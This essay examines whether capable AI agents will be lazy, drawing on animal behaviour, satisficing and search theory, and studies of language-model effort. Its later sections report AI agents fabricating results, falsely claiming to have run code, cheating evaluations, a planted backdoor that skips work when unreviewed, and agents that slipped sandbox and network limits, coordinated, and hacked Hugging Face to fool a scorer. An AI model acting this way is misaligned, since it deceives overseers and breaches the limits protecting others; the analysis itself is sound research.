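Activity can also injure an animal or wear it out. Fradin and colleagues list avoiding predators and escaping the heat among the reasons animals rest. A bee researcher told Sims that a worker bee's flight muscles hold a fixed supply of fuel, and that she dies after about 500 miles, whether she flies them in five days or eight weeks. *Optimization of short-term animal behaviour and the currency of time* (Tolkamp, Emmans and colleagues, 2002) considers the more general idea that using energy damages the body, so if an animal can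 use only a certain amount in its lifetime, it has a reason to use it carefully.

Computers also wear out, but their owners can replace them, and a program can move to a new machine with its memory and abilities intact. A robot that could damage itself by falling down the stairs has more reason to be careful. An AI might also avoid conspicuous actions because people would shut it down if they caught it misbehaving, but that wouldn't give it a reason to avoid hard work.

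The idea of reserve labour applies more easily to machines. Charbonneau and colleagues point out that computer systems perform better with some spare processing power, just as suppliers keep extra stock in case demand rises. The right size for a reserve depends on how much demand varies and how predictable it is. A company might therefore leave half of its AI agents idle on a quiet day. But it would be keeping them for busier days, so we could not infer from their idleness what the company could do with all of them working.

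Mental effort may feel unpleasant for another reason. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that concentrating on one task means neglecting others, and that the unpleasant feeling prompts us to consider whether we have something better to do. Economists call what we give up an opportunity cost. Researchers have not agreed on this explanation. Some think that concentration puts a biological burden on the brain, which a machine would not share.

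A machine would still have opportunity costs, though, because a processor working on one problem is not working on another. Its owners could reduce these costs by adding processors or running more copies of the program, but could not eliminate them. An opportunity cost is a reason to do something else rather than nothing. If an AI neglected the accounts because its attention was limited, it might be giving that attention to something it valued more, which would be little reassurance if it valued making paperclips.

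### Does intelligence make agents lazy?

The few examples here aren't a systematic comparison, but they give no support to the idea that intelligence causes laziness. If it did, we would expect cleverer species to be idler. Yet ants are idle most of the time, the female fence lizard rests 98% of the time according to Sims, and people seem to spend more time working than most other animals. Diet seems to predict idleness better. A lion can eat 66 pounds of meat at a sitting and then lie around for days, whereas Herbers suggests that animals such as caribou have to eat enormous quantities to get enough of nutrients like sodium.

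Differences between people are harder to interpret. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, people with higher IQs were more likely to avoid the demanding option. The correlation was 0.21, so IQ accounted for only about 4% of the variation between participants. The demand selection task also gives people no incentive to choose the harder option, so it is sensible to avoid it. Participants with higher IQs may have noticed sooner which option was harder. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* mentions some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid effort more.

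However, people with more "need for cognition", psychologists' term for a tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, generally do slightly better on intelligence tests. David and colleagues found no sign that effort felt more or less unpleasant to people with a university education. Overall, more intelligent people may be somewhat fonder of thinking and somewhat quicker to avoid it when it is pointless. An AI with both traits would waste less effort without necessarily attempting less.

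No study of animals or people can completely separate the effects of intelligence from those of the body, since every subject has an evolved body that runs on food. But the evidence much better supports the claim that evolved bodies save energy than the claim that intelligence makes agents lazy. Saving energy is also compatible with great exertion later. Sims describes a Hudson Bay polar bear that had moved less than 200 yards in two weeks. It was waiting for the bay to freeze so that it could walk out and hunt seals.

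## Is laziness a failure to maximise, or maximising with effort counted as a cost?

A lion that sleeps all afternoon may be making the best use of its energy, or it may be following a crude rule that is good enough to keep lions alive. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have offered the same two explanations of why people settle for less than the best. The difference matters for AI because an agent that weighs effort against results will do more when results take less effort, but one that follows a fixed rule may not.

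### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people make complicated choices by valuing and ranking every possible outcome, as the ideal chooser of economic theory would. His satisficer sorts outcomes into two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is enough and take the first offer that reaches it. An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that sellers don't always face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more.

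He also expected the threshold to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent that keeps failing can also widen its search instead of lowering its standards, and a more persistent agent will do this more. This kind of satisficer is less inclined to stop than one that wants ten paperclips and no more. If it became much better at finding options, it might no longer be satisfied with what it used to accept.

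### When looking further has a price

Economists soon found that stopping early could be the best policy. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices vary and each visit takes time. Suppose half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller can expect to pay $2.50. The lowest price from two sellers averages $2.25, from three $2.125 and from four about $2.06. Each extra visit saves half as much as the one before, so if a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should visit three sellers. Someone buying a thousand of the same item saves a thousand times as much per visit and should visit thirteen.

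This buyer fixes the number of visits in advance, which is wasteful, because someone who finds a price of $2 at the first shop has no reason to try another. It is better to decide after each price whether to keep looking. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, a survey of the theory, prove that if each look costs the same and the searcher knows how the options are distributed, the best rule is to set a threshold and take the first option that reaches it, which to an onlooker looks the same as satisficing.

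*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on when to stop, works out the threshold for a simple case. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the most anyone would pay. Each offer costs the seller an amount c, perhaps in advertising. If she refuses one, she can't recover what she has spent, but otherwise she is back where she started. So the amount she can expect from carrying on, v, is the same after every refusal. She should accept any offer of at least v, her threshold, and refuse anything lower.

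To find v, imagine that she has an offer of exactly v. The next offer has a probability of 1 − v of being higher, and if it is higher, it will exceed v by (1 − v)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more offer, (1 − v)²/2. At the threshold this gain only just covers the cost:

(1 − v)²/2 = c, so v = 1 − √(2c)

Each offer has a probability of 1 − v of reaching the threshold, so she will see 1/(1 − v) = 1/√(2c) offers on average. The formula works for costs up to ½. If offers cost more than that, she should take the first one, whatever it is. She gains nothing from being able to go back to an earlier offer, because any offer worth going back to was worth accepting at the time.

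| Cost of each offer | Threshold | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average total cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The seller is a maximiser whose utility is the price she gets minus what she spends on getting it, though a neighbour who saw her accept 0.8 when someone else might have paid 0.95 could call her lazy. When getting an offer costs 400 times less, she looks at twenty times as many offers and still spends less in total. If offers cost nothing to get, she would have no reason to stop, since she could always hope to improve on 0.999.

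A searcher's persistence depends on more than the burden of effort. McMillan and Rothschild show that a searcher becomes less picky when she loses more by waiting, and more picky when the options vary more. An agent that seems easy to please may therefore be choosing among options that are much the same.

A satisficer whose threshold is always 0.8 behaves exactly like the seller when offers cost 0.02 each. When the cost falls to 0.00005, the satisficer still stops after about five offers, while the seller looks at about a hundred. Simon's satisficer would fall somewhere between them, because its threshold would rise as good offers became easier to find, but not necessarily to 0.99.

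The argument that AI will be lazy because people are lazy therefore depends on which of these agents people resemble. If people are like the seller, they settle for good enough because looking further takes effort, and an AI that could look further with almost no effort would not share that habit.

### Effort as a cost inside the agent

The seller pays for offers with money, but an agent can also use up attention or computation. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, apply the same reasoning to mental effort. "Control" here means the processes that keep someone working towards a goal despite distractions and habits. In the Stroop task, for instance, people see the word "green" in red letters and have to name the colour of the letters. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control.

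Shenhav and colleagues propose that a region towards the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates what each possible use of control is worth:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

EVC is the expected value of control. The signal specifies which task to concentrate on and how hard, and the state is the person's current situation. The sum is an expected utility, and the cost subtracted from it rises with the intensity of control. The brain chooses the signal with the highest EVC.

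Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points. Low, medium and high concentration give a 60%, 80% and 90% chance of getting it, and cost 0, 1 and 3 points. The expected totals are 6, 7 and 6, so medium concentration is best. If the answer is worth 30 points, the totals become 18, 23 and 24, so high concentration is best. High concentration is also best if the answer is still worth 10 points but the costs are cut to a tenth.

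Researchers disagree about why concentration is a burden for people. For an AI, it matters more that the model represents laziness entirely by one term. Without that term, an agent would have the same goals but would concentrate as hard as it could whenever doing so even slightly improved its chances of achieving them.

Limited computation needs different treatment, because an agent that runs out of time has not chosen to save effort. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested judging such an agent by its program instead of by each action. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment.

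Suppose a machine has one second to read the address on each letter before the letter drops off the belt. One program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds. Another reads 90% correctly and takes half a second. If these are the only programs available, the faster, less accurate one is bounded optimal. On a processor three times as fast, the more accurate program finishes in time and becomes the better choice. An onlooker would see the machine's work go from careless to careful, even though its goal had stayed the same.

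Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in their 2020 account of resource-rational analysis. They ask which of the mental strategies available to a human brain would give the best results after subtracting the cost of the time and computation it uses, then compare that strategy with what people do. Some apparent mistakes turn out to be sensible by this standard. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from an arbitrary number usually stop too close to it. But if each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, the time saved by stopping early may justify a small error.

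A researcher who chooses the cost of effort after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit look optimal, just as even a robot lying on the floor maximises some utility function. A fair test requires measuring the cost separately, or changing it and predicting how people will respond.

### Deciding how long to think

The seller could calculate her threshold only because she already knew what offers cost and how much they varied. Simon had worked out a similar rule in an appendix to his 1955 article, six years before Stigler wrote about search. He showed that the lowest price the seller should accept on any day is the price she can expect if she refuses and acts optimally from then on. But he noted that calculating it requires almost complete information about the offers she might receive on every later day. He therefore objected to treating satisficing as optimal search, because "the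 behaving organism does not in general know these costs".

Stigler conceded part of this. He wrote that a buyer in a completely new market has no idea how much prices vary, and therefore no idea how much searching would be rational. The buyer would have to learn this while searching, and Stigler left that problem to others.

Learning where to set the threshold leads to a regress. The seller could collect a few offers first, but she would need to decide how many. To do that, she would have to estimate how much one more offer would improve her threshold, which also takes thought. She could then ask whether that thought was worthwhile, and so on without end. At some point, an agent with limited time has to act on a rule that it has not shown to be the best.

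Often this does little harm. When each offer costs 0.005, a seller who uses the best threshold, 0.9, makes 0.9 on average after paying for her search, and one who uses a threshold of 0.8 makes 0.875. If working out the best threshold costs more than the 0.025 difference, she would do better not to bother. But she can't be sure whether it does until she has worked out the best threshold.

Russell and Subramanian's approach avoids the regress by having the optimising done outside the agent. The machine that reads addresses does not calculate how long to think, because its programmer has already decided. Evolution might do the same for an animal, and training for an AI. But programmers, evolution and training find a program that did better than the alternatives that were tested, not the best possible one.

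Some researchers conclude that satisficing is not a kind of optimisation. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, rejects the view that bounded rationality is just optimisation under constraints. In 1956 Simon imagined a creature that has to find food before its reserves run out and can see only a short distance. It wanders until it sees food, then heads for it. If food is plentiful enough, the creature is very likely to survive, although it has no utility function and never compares one option with another. People can sell houses in much the same way. As Simon described it, a seller who lacks the information to calculate anything starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until somebody meets it.

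If human laziness consists of rules of thumb like these, reducing the effort involved might not get rid of it. Someone might keep taking the first flat that will do, even after websites have made it easy to compare hundreds. This helps the argument for lazy AI in one way, because an AI with such a rule might keep it however fast its processor became. But it also weakens the reason for expecting an AI to have the rule. Limited time and knowledge explain why an agent needs some rule for stopping, but not whether the rule stops it after one paperclip factory or a thousand.

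Simon did not think the two explanations were completely opposed. An agent can follow a rule of thumb from day to day and still adjust the rule sensibly when circumstances change. It then roughly optimises its choice of rule, but not its daily decisions. People probably do something like this. For an AI, the practical question is how the point at which it stops working would change if the work took less effort, and we can't answer that from either theory without evidence about how the AI works.

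### Are there too many possibilities to maximise?

Heylighen's case against maximisers rests on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Outside games and texts, there is no fixed list of things that could happen next, so he regards the number of sequences as effectively unbounded.

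He then imagines an AI that wants to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to list termites, rust, blackouts, sunspots and every person alive, find the best remedy for each, and check how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the rust. No amount of computing power could complete this task. Heylighen concludes that even an AI built to maximise would be extremely unlikely to achieve the instrumental goals needed to exterminate humanity.

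When Heylighen calls realistic utility functions uncomputable, he conflates scoring an outcome with finding the action that leads to the best one. Scoring is sometimes hard, and he argues persuasively that nobody could write down a formula for everything people value. But counting paperclips is easy, and an AI could compare two plans by estimating how many paperclips each would produce. His chess and language figures show only that it could not compare every plan. That rules out a strict maximiser, as Grace also accepts, but it leaves open how good a plan the AI could find without comparing them all.

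The house seller example suggests an answer. There are infinitely many possible offers between 0 and 1, but when offers cost her little, she looks at about a hundred and gets 0.995 on average. Similarly, an agent that picks 460 plans at random has about a 99% chance of including one from the best 1%, whether there are a million plans or 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Random picking fails when good plans are very rare. Nearly all of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 500 words are gibberish, and so is nearly everything in the best 1% of them. The agent needs a way to ignore bad options without examining them, and chess players have one. Simon estimated that, in the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player could go about 10²⁴ ways. In each of two positions he tried, he reduced this to fewer than 100 lines of play by looking for clearly winning positions and working out whether he could force one. A player who thinks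 like this is looking for a good move instead of the best one.

Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can limit the explosion of possibilities, and says that language models avoid it by considering only the next few plausible steps. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which he thinks also teaches them human values. He therefore thinks that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. The argument from uncomputability bases safety on there being too many possibilities, whereas this one bases it on the model narrowing them down in a similar way to people.

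But a system can narrow down possibilities effectively without having human values. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It rates moves only by how much they help it win.

The real world is much more complex than chess, and Heylighen expects extra computing power to bring diminishing returns when an AI has to predict people, markets or the weather, because reliable information runs out. That would limit any agent's plans. But he says more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as coding, and breaking into computers, which Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to do, is more like coding than weather forecasting. An AI that couldn't foresee every obstacle might also have reason to gather more money and computing power than its plan required, just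 as people save for emergencies.

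## Do current AI systems avoid effort?

AI systems often do less than users ask, and sometimes less than they can. No study so far shows that a system dislikes work, and most of these failures have plausible explanations other than laziness, even though they can look like it.

In late 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, complained that it had become lazy. If they asked for a program, it might write the first few functions and leave comments telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. In January 2024 it released a new version meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished.

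ChatGPT's instructions include the date, and some users suspected that it was imitating a "winter break", having learned from human writing that people do less in December. The developer Rob Lynch reported that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly shorter answers when told it was December than when told it was May. Others who tried the same test did not find the difference, and nobody has confirmed the explanation.

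An AI system may stop short of finishing a task for reasons other than a dislike of work. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for ten recipes and gets six. The chatbot may be unable to produce ten, in which case encouragement won't help. Its provider may have capped the length of its answers, in which case raising the cap would produce the other four. Its training may have favoured short answers, so that it stops early even when it has room for more. Or it may be averse to effort and weigh each recipe against the work of writing it, in which case it should write more recipes when they are short or when more depends on them.

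Trained brevity and effort aversion are hard to tell apart, because training that penalises long answers could produce either. A model might learn a fixed habit of writing about 300 words, or it might learn effort aversion, trading off something like the cost term in the expected value of control against success.

### Missing parts and short answers

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It asked for an explanation of five topics in quantum mechanics, a list of at least eight difficulties in giving AI human values, and a 1,000-word essay. It then repeated the requests with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible.

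| Model | Request | Words in ordinary answer | Words when told to be exhaustive | Missing from ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five topics | 313 | 552 | Two topics |
| GPT-4o | Eight difficulties | 299 | 269 | Three difficulties |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | About two thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek | Five topics | 152 | 414 | About 70% of the expected content |
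| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

Ma and Liu call laziness "pervasive", but five combinations of model and request are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They counted an answer as lazy if it was much shorter than requested and missed at least one explicit requirement. This definition ignores why the answer fell short, so a model that was incapable of writing 1,000 words would also count as lazy.

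For the essay, at least, trained brevity is a better explanation than inability, because GPT-4o wrote 988 words when pushed. Ma and Liu suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have marked down long-winded ones. The extra instruction may not fully explain the longer essay, because the researchers also made the model's choice of words more random when they added it. The instruction also didn't lengthen GPT-4o's list of difficulties.

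The models had probably not forgotten what the user wanted. In another experiment, Ma and Liu gave them twelve facts to remember and then sent 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text at every turn of a conversation. GPT-4o still recalled all twelve facts correctly after 140 turns, and the DeepSeek model did so after 200. But repeating facts is easier than planning an answer with many parts, so a model could remember every requirement and still not meet all of them.

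Small errors also add up. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 finding by Harada and colleagues that GPT-4o followed all the instructions in a set of ten only about 15% of the time. A model that had an 83% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, would do about as badly even if it had no tendency to save effort. Harada and colleagues doubled the success rate by having the model check its answer against the instructions and correct it. This suggests that many of the omissions were oversights, although checking might also help a model that was avoiding effort.

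Developers can train a model to leave work unfinished. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this to a small model, Qwen3-8B, to test a way of detecting hidden behaviour. The model did a task for only some of the items on a list when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and otherwise behaved normally. In ten attempts to draw out the habit with specially written prompts, the model showed it no more often than a comparison model that had not learned it.

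The experiment is no evidence that models are naturally lazy, because the researchers put the laziness there deliberately. When Kane and colleagues tried to teach the same laziness to five test models by adjusting 5% of each model's parameters (the numbers that training changes), all five struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it in hidden form. This does not show that models resist laziness. The researchers suspect that the models struggled because the examples of laziness were lists of items, whereas the examples of other behaviours were ordinary prose.

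### Thinking less about harder puzzles

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) is a rough measure of how much effort a model puts into a problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used this measure to study reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on four kinds of puzzle.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The researchers could make the puzzle harder by adding discs, without changing its rules. They collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty.

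As the puzzles got harder, the models at first used more tokens. But close to the point where they stopped getting any answers right, they began to use fewer, and so seemed to reduce their effort when they should have increased it. Most were still well below their token limit, which was 64,000 for some models. The drop in token use was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

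*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with help from an AI model, argued that the puzzles required longer answers than the models could give. According to the technology site 9to5Mac (2025), it quoted a model that broke off its list of moves with the words "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens." The reply soon spread widely. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Lawsen later said it was a joke and full of errors.

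The limit on length does not explain most of the collapse. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight discs, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail, take about 2,550 tokens. Twelve discs take about 41,000, and a single list of moves first exceeds the 64,000-token limit at thirteen. A model might run out sooner if it wrote the list several times while working, but Shojaee and colleagues found that thinking became shorter while tokens were still available.

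The sentence about saving tokens may not reveal the model's reason for stopping either. People often cut a repetitive list short and say the pattern continues, so a model trained on their writing could do the same. Or it may have learned in training that very long answers get low scores.

Another of Lawsen's objections, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river, and no one can be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can't get more than five pairs across, yet the original study included larger groups and counted the models' answers as failures. Spending less effort on an impossible puzzle is sensible if the model can tell that it is impossible.

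But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves, although it could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They also gave models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, and the models failed at about the same number of discs as before. This should have helped if they had failed because they were saving effort on finding a solution. A better explanation is that they couldn't carry out a long series of exact steps, though reluctance to write them all out would also fit.

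It is less clear why the models produced less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. They may have estimated that success was too unlikely to be worth the effort, like Richter's volunteers faced with an impossible task. But a model might also produce less reasoning because it has learned how long such reasoning usually is, without estimating its chances of success.

The results on the easy puzzles count against a general preference for less effort. The models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, when such a preference would have led them to stop at the right one.

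The experiment also prevented the models from saving effort by running code. Lawrence Chan, another critic of the study, asked why it should matter what a language model can do alone, when products such as ChatGPT also give it tools for running code. A short program can print every move for ten discs. An efficient agent would write that program, and failing to list the 1,023 moves by hand would not make it lazy.

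### Ability that goes unused

To show that a model is holding back, a researcher needs to know how well it could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated this by testing the parts of a task separately. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

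Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it does when measuring is its only task. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choice. A less capable model can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has, so the measure distinguishes lacking an ability from not using it.

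The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a simulated world of three to five blocks, running each task 30 times. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Suppose two blocks are 9 cm and 9.5 cm tall. A model that measures each once has about a 35% chance of judging the shorter one to be taller. If it measures each nine times and takes the averages, the chance falls to about 13%.

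Every model took fewer measurements when it needed block heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but didn't. The towers it built were worse than it could have made.

No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The researchers checked whether the models had become worse at handling a longer conversation, and found that this did not explain the drop. But several models used their full ability on a task meant to require hard thinking, in which they were told the blocks' heights and only had to work out how to divide the blocks into two equal towers. They may have neglected measuring because it was repetitive or because it came early in a longer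 job. The researchers wonder whether some models become less "impatient" when a step comes last.

Another test gave the models 15 blocks to stack and made the tower collapse partway through. They could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that had used more of their ability on the other tasks also tended to build higher towers. This suggests that a model's willingness to persevere is fairly stable across tasks.

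Everitt and colleagues also tried to motivate Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. But even with encouragement, it did much less well than it could have. A person's effort would probably change in the same direction, but the model may only have been following an instruction about how carefully to work.

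Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing effort aversion, because the models had the ability but applied less of it when there was more to do. Stigler's buyer, who visits fewer shops when each visit costs more, shows how that could happen without any failure of reasoning. But the experiment did not vary the effort each measurement took, so it can't show that the models were making such a trade-off. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block nine times. They compare this training pressure to animals' need to save energy. If they are right, the models' tendency to save effort came from training and had little to do with their intelligence.

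The experiment also needs repeating with newer systems. The researchers tested these models in March and April 2025. They tried reasoning models too, but had to exclude them because those models often invented the results of their own actions.

### Stopping early on long jobs

By 2026, researchers were giving AI agents jobs that lasted hours. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could repeat the data analysis from 20 published biology studies, starting from the raw data. A model's score was the proportion of required files that came close enough to the published results to support the same main conclusions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48.

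The average attempt took 6.8 hours and used 102 million tokens, and the longest reached the 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues had another AI model read a record of each of the 260 attempts and label what had gone wrong. "Premature termination" was about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. Only one of the 65 highest-scoring attempts ended prematurely.

That is weaker evidence that lazy agents fail than it sounds, because the label covers two very different things. An agent received it if it declared the work finished too early, or if it ran out of time or turns before writing every file. Only the first could be laziness. Agents that stopped early were also likely to score low because a missing file scored zero. And agents had instructions to be efficient with tools and resources, so some of their economy may have come from following those instructions.

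Agents in the lowest-scoring attempts were also 2.2 times as likely as average to keep repeating a failed command without working out why it had failed. Weaker models did not consistently do less work. Models that scored below 0.4 averaged between 8 million and 285 million tokens per task, while those that scored higher averaged between 28 million and 179 million. A model that doesn't know how to fix a problem may stop or keep repeating failed commands, so inability could explain both behaviours.

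*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture. The researchers had one AI system look for ways to improve another's "harness", the prompts, tools and code that turn a language model into an agent. Their main test model, Qwen3.6-27B, often used up its whole thinking allowance without producing an answer. It also tended to submit work without checking it.

The successful changes addressed these two problems. One switched off the model's thinking only after it had run out of control, and another made the agent check its work before submitting it. With the improved harnesses, the model's success rate on new tasks rose by between 9 and 15 percentage points on six of the seven task sets. The gain on the seventh was smaller and could have been due to chance. Since the model itself never changed, it must already have been able to do the extra tasks in the right conditions.

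Gemini 3 Flash thought too little on difficult mathematics problems, partly because of its reasoning setting. Turning that setting up raised its success rate by 15.3 points. The same change lowered a larger Qwen model's success rate by 15.7 points when added to an already improved harness. Qwen's trouble was not a lack of room to think, at least on programming problems, where giving the 27B model sixteen times as many tokens did not produce the same gain as the new harness.

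In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "lazy reasoning" for a kind of overthinking, in which a model writes long, repetitive reflections but doesn't break the task into steps. They noticed it when Qwen3-8B had to use several tools over the course of a conversation. Instructions that divided the task into steps helped, and so did training the model to divide the task itself. After training, its accuracy on one set of such conversations rose from 33% to 64%. The model had been putting in plenty of effort but lacked a skill, so its "laziness" is nearly the opposite of the kind Ma and Liu describe.

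### Shortcuts

An agent can also avoid work by faking it. Some agents in *BixBench3* filled their files with invented or placeholder values instead of analysing the data, and this was more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. The label for this behaviour also covered fabrication to hide a failed or incomplete analysis, and in those cases the agent may have tried to analyse the data first and been unable to finish.

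A model can deceive because it is unable to do a task, even when it has no effort to avoid. Kane and colleagues studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claimed to have run code when it had no means of running any. They had not trained it to do this. Other researchers had found the behaviour by searching for prompts that made the model misbehave. Because the model couldn't run code, the false claims didn't save it any work. It may have learned that answers which report a successful test look better than answers which don't.

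AI systems now cheat often enough that it is hard to measure what they can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, but they differ more than twentyfold, so the model must have cheated on many of the tasks that most affect the estimate.

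This is reward hacking, and it needn't come from a dislike of effort. A model rewarded in training for passing tests has a reason to use any method that passes them. Sometimes the easiest method is to fake the result, and then an agent that cares only about its score would behave like an effort-averse one. To tell them apart, a researcher could offer a task that is easy to do honestly but uncertain to pass, along with a way of cheating that is laborious but certain to work. The effort-averse agent would be more inclined to do the task honestly, while the agent that cares only about its score would cheat.

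METR's three figures aren't enough to tell which kind of agent GPT-5.6 Sol resembles, but its record on long tasks gives some indication. Although it cheated often on METR's tasks, it also ranked first on BixBench3, where the average attempt lasted nearly seven hours.

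## Do current AI systems pursue goals persistently and consistently?

An agent is persistent if it keeps working when the work is long or difficult, and consistent if its work keeps serving the same goal. A novelist who writes all day but starts a new book every week is persistent but not consistent, and one who spends an hour on the same book every Sunday is the reverse. A maximiser has both qualities, so evidence that AI systems lack either one counts against the maximiser model, although only a lack of persistence would look like laziness.

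Some current AI agents are extremely persistent. The evidence on consistency is mixed, partly because researchers have measured several different things under that name.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon for the leading models has grown from minutes in 2023 to hours in 2026, but the recent estimates are quite uncertain, and its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differ widely.

The time horizon does not measure persistence directly, because a model may need much less time for a task than a person would. The horizon can also grow without models becoming more persistent, simply because they make fewer mistakes. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

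Still, a model that completes half of all tasks of a certain length can't be abandoning most of them early. Longer time horizons therefore limit how lazy the models can be, at least on tasks like METR's.

### The Hugging Face incident

How an agent behaves when stuck is a better guide to its persistence. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent".

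OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found ways round both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

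OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents using the most reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident. By contrast, Richter's volunteers held back when their task was impossible, and the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* wrote less when a puzzle was too hard for them.

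METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, and they hoped records of other test runs would help them fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many of them working. The worry was mistaken because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so agents that had it could have submitted it and passed. Some had found it days earlier, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

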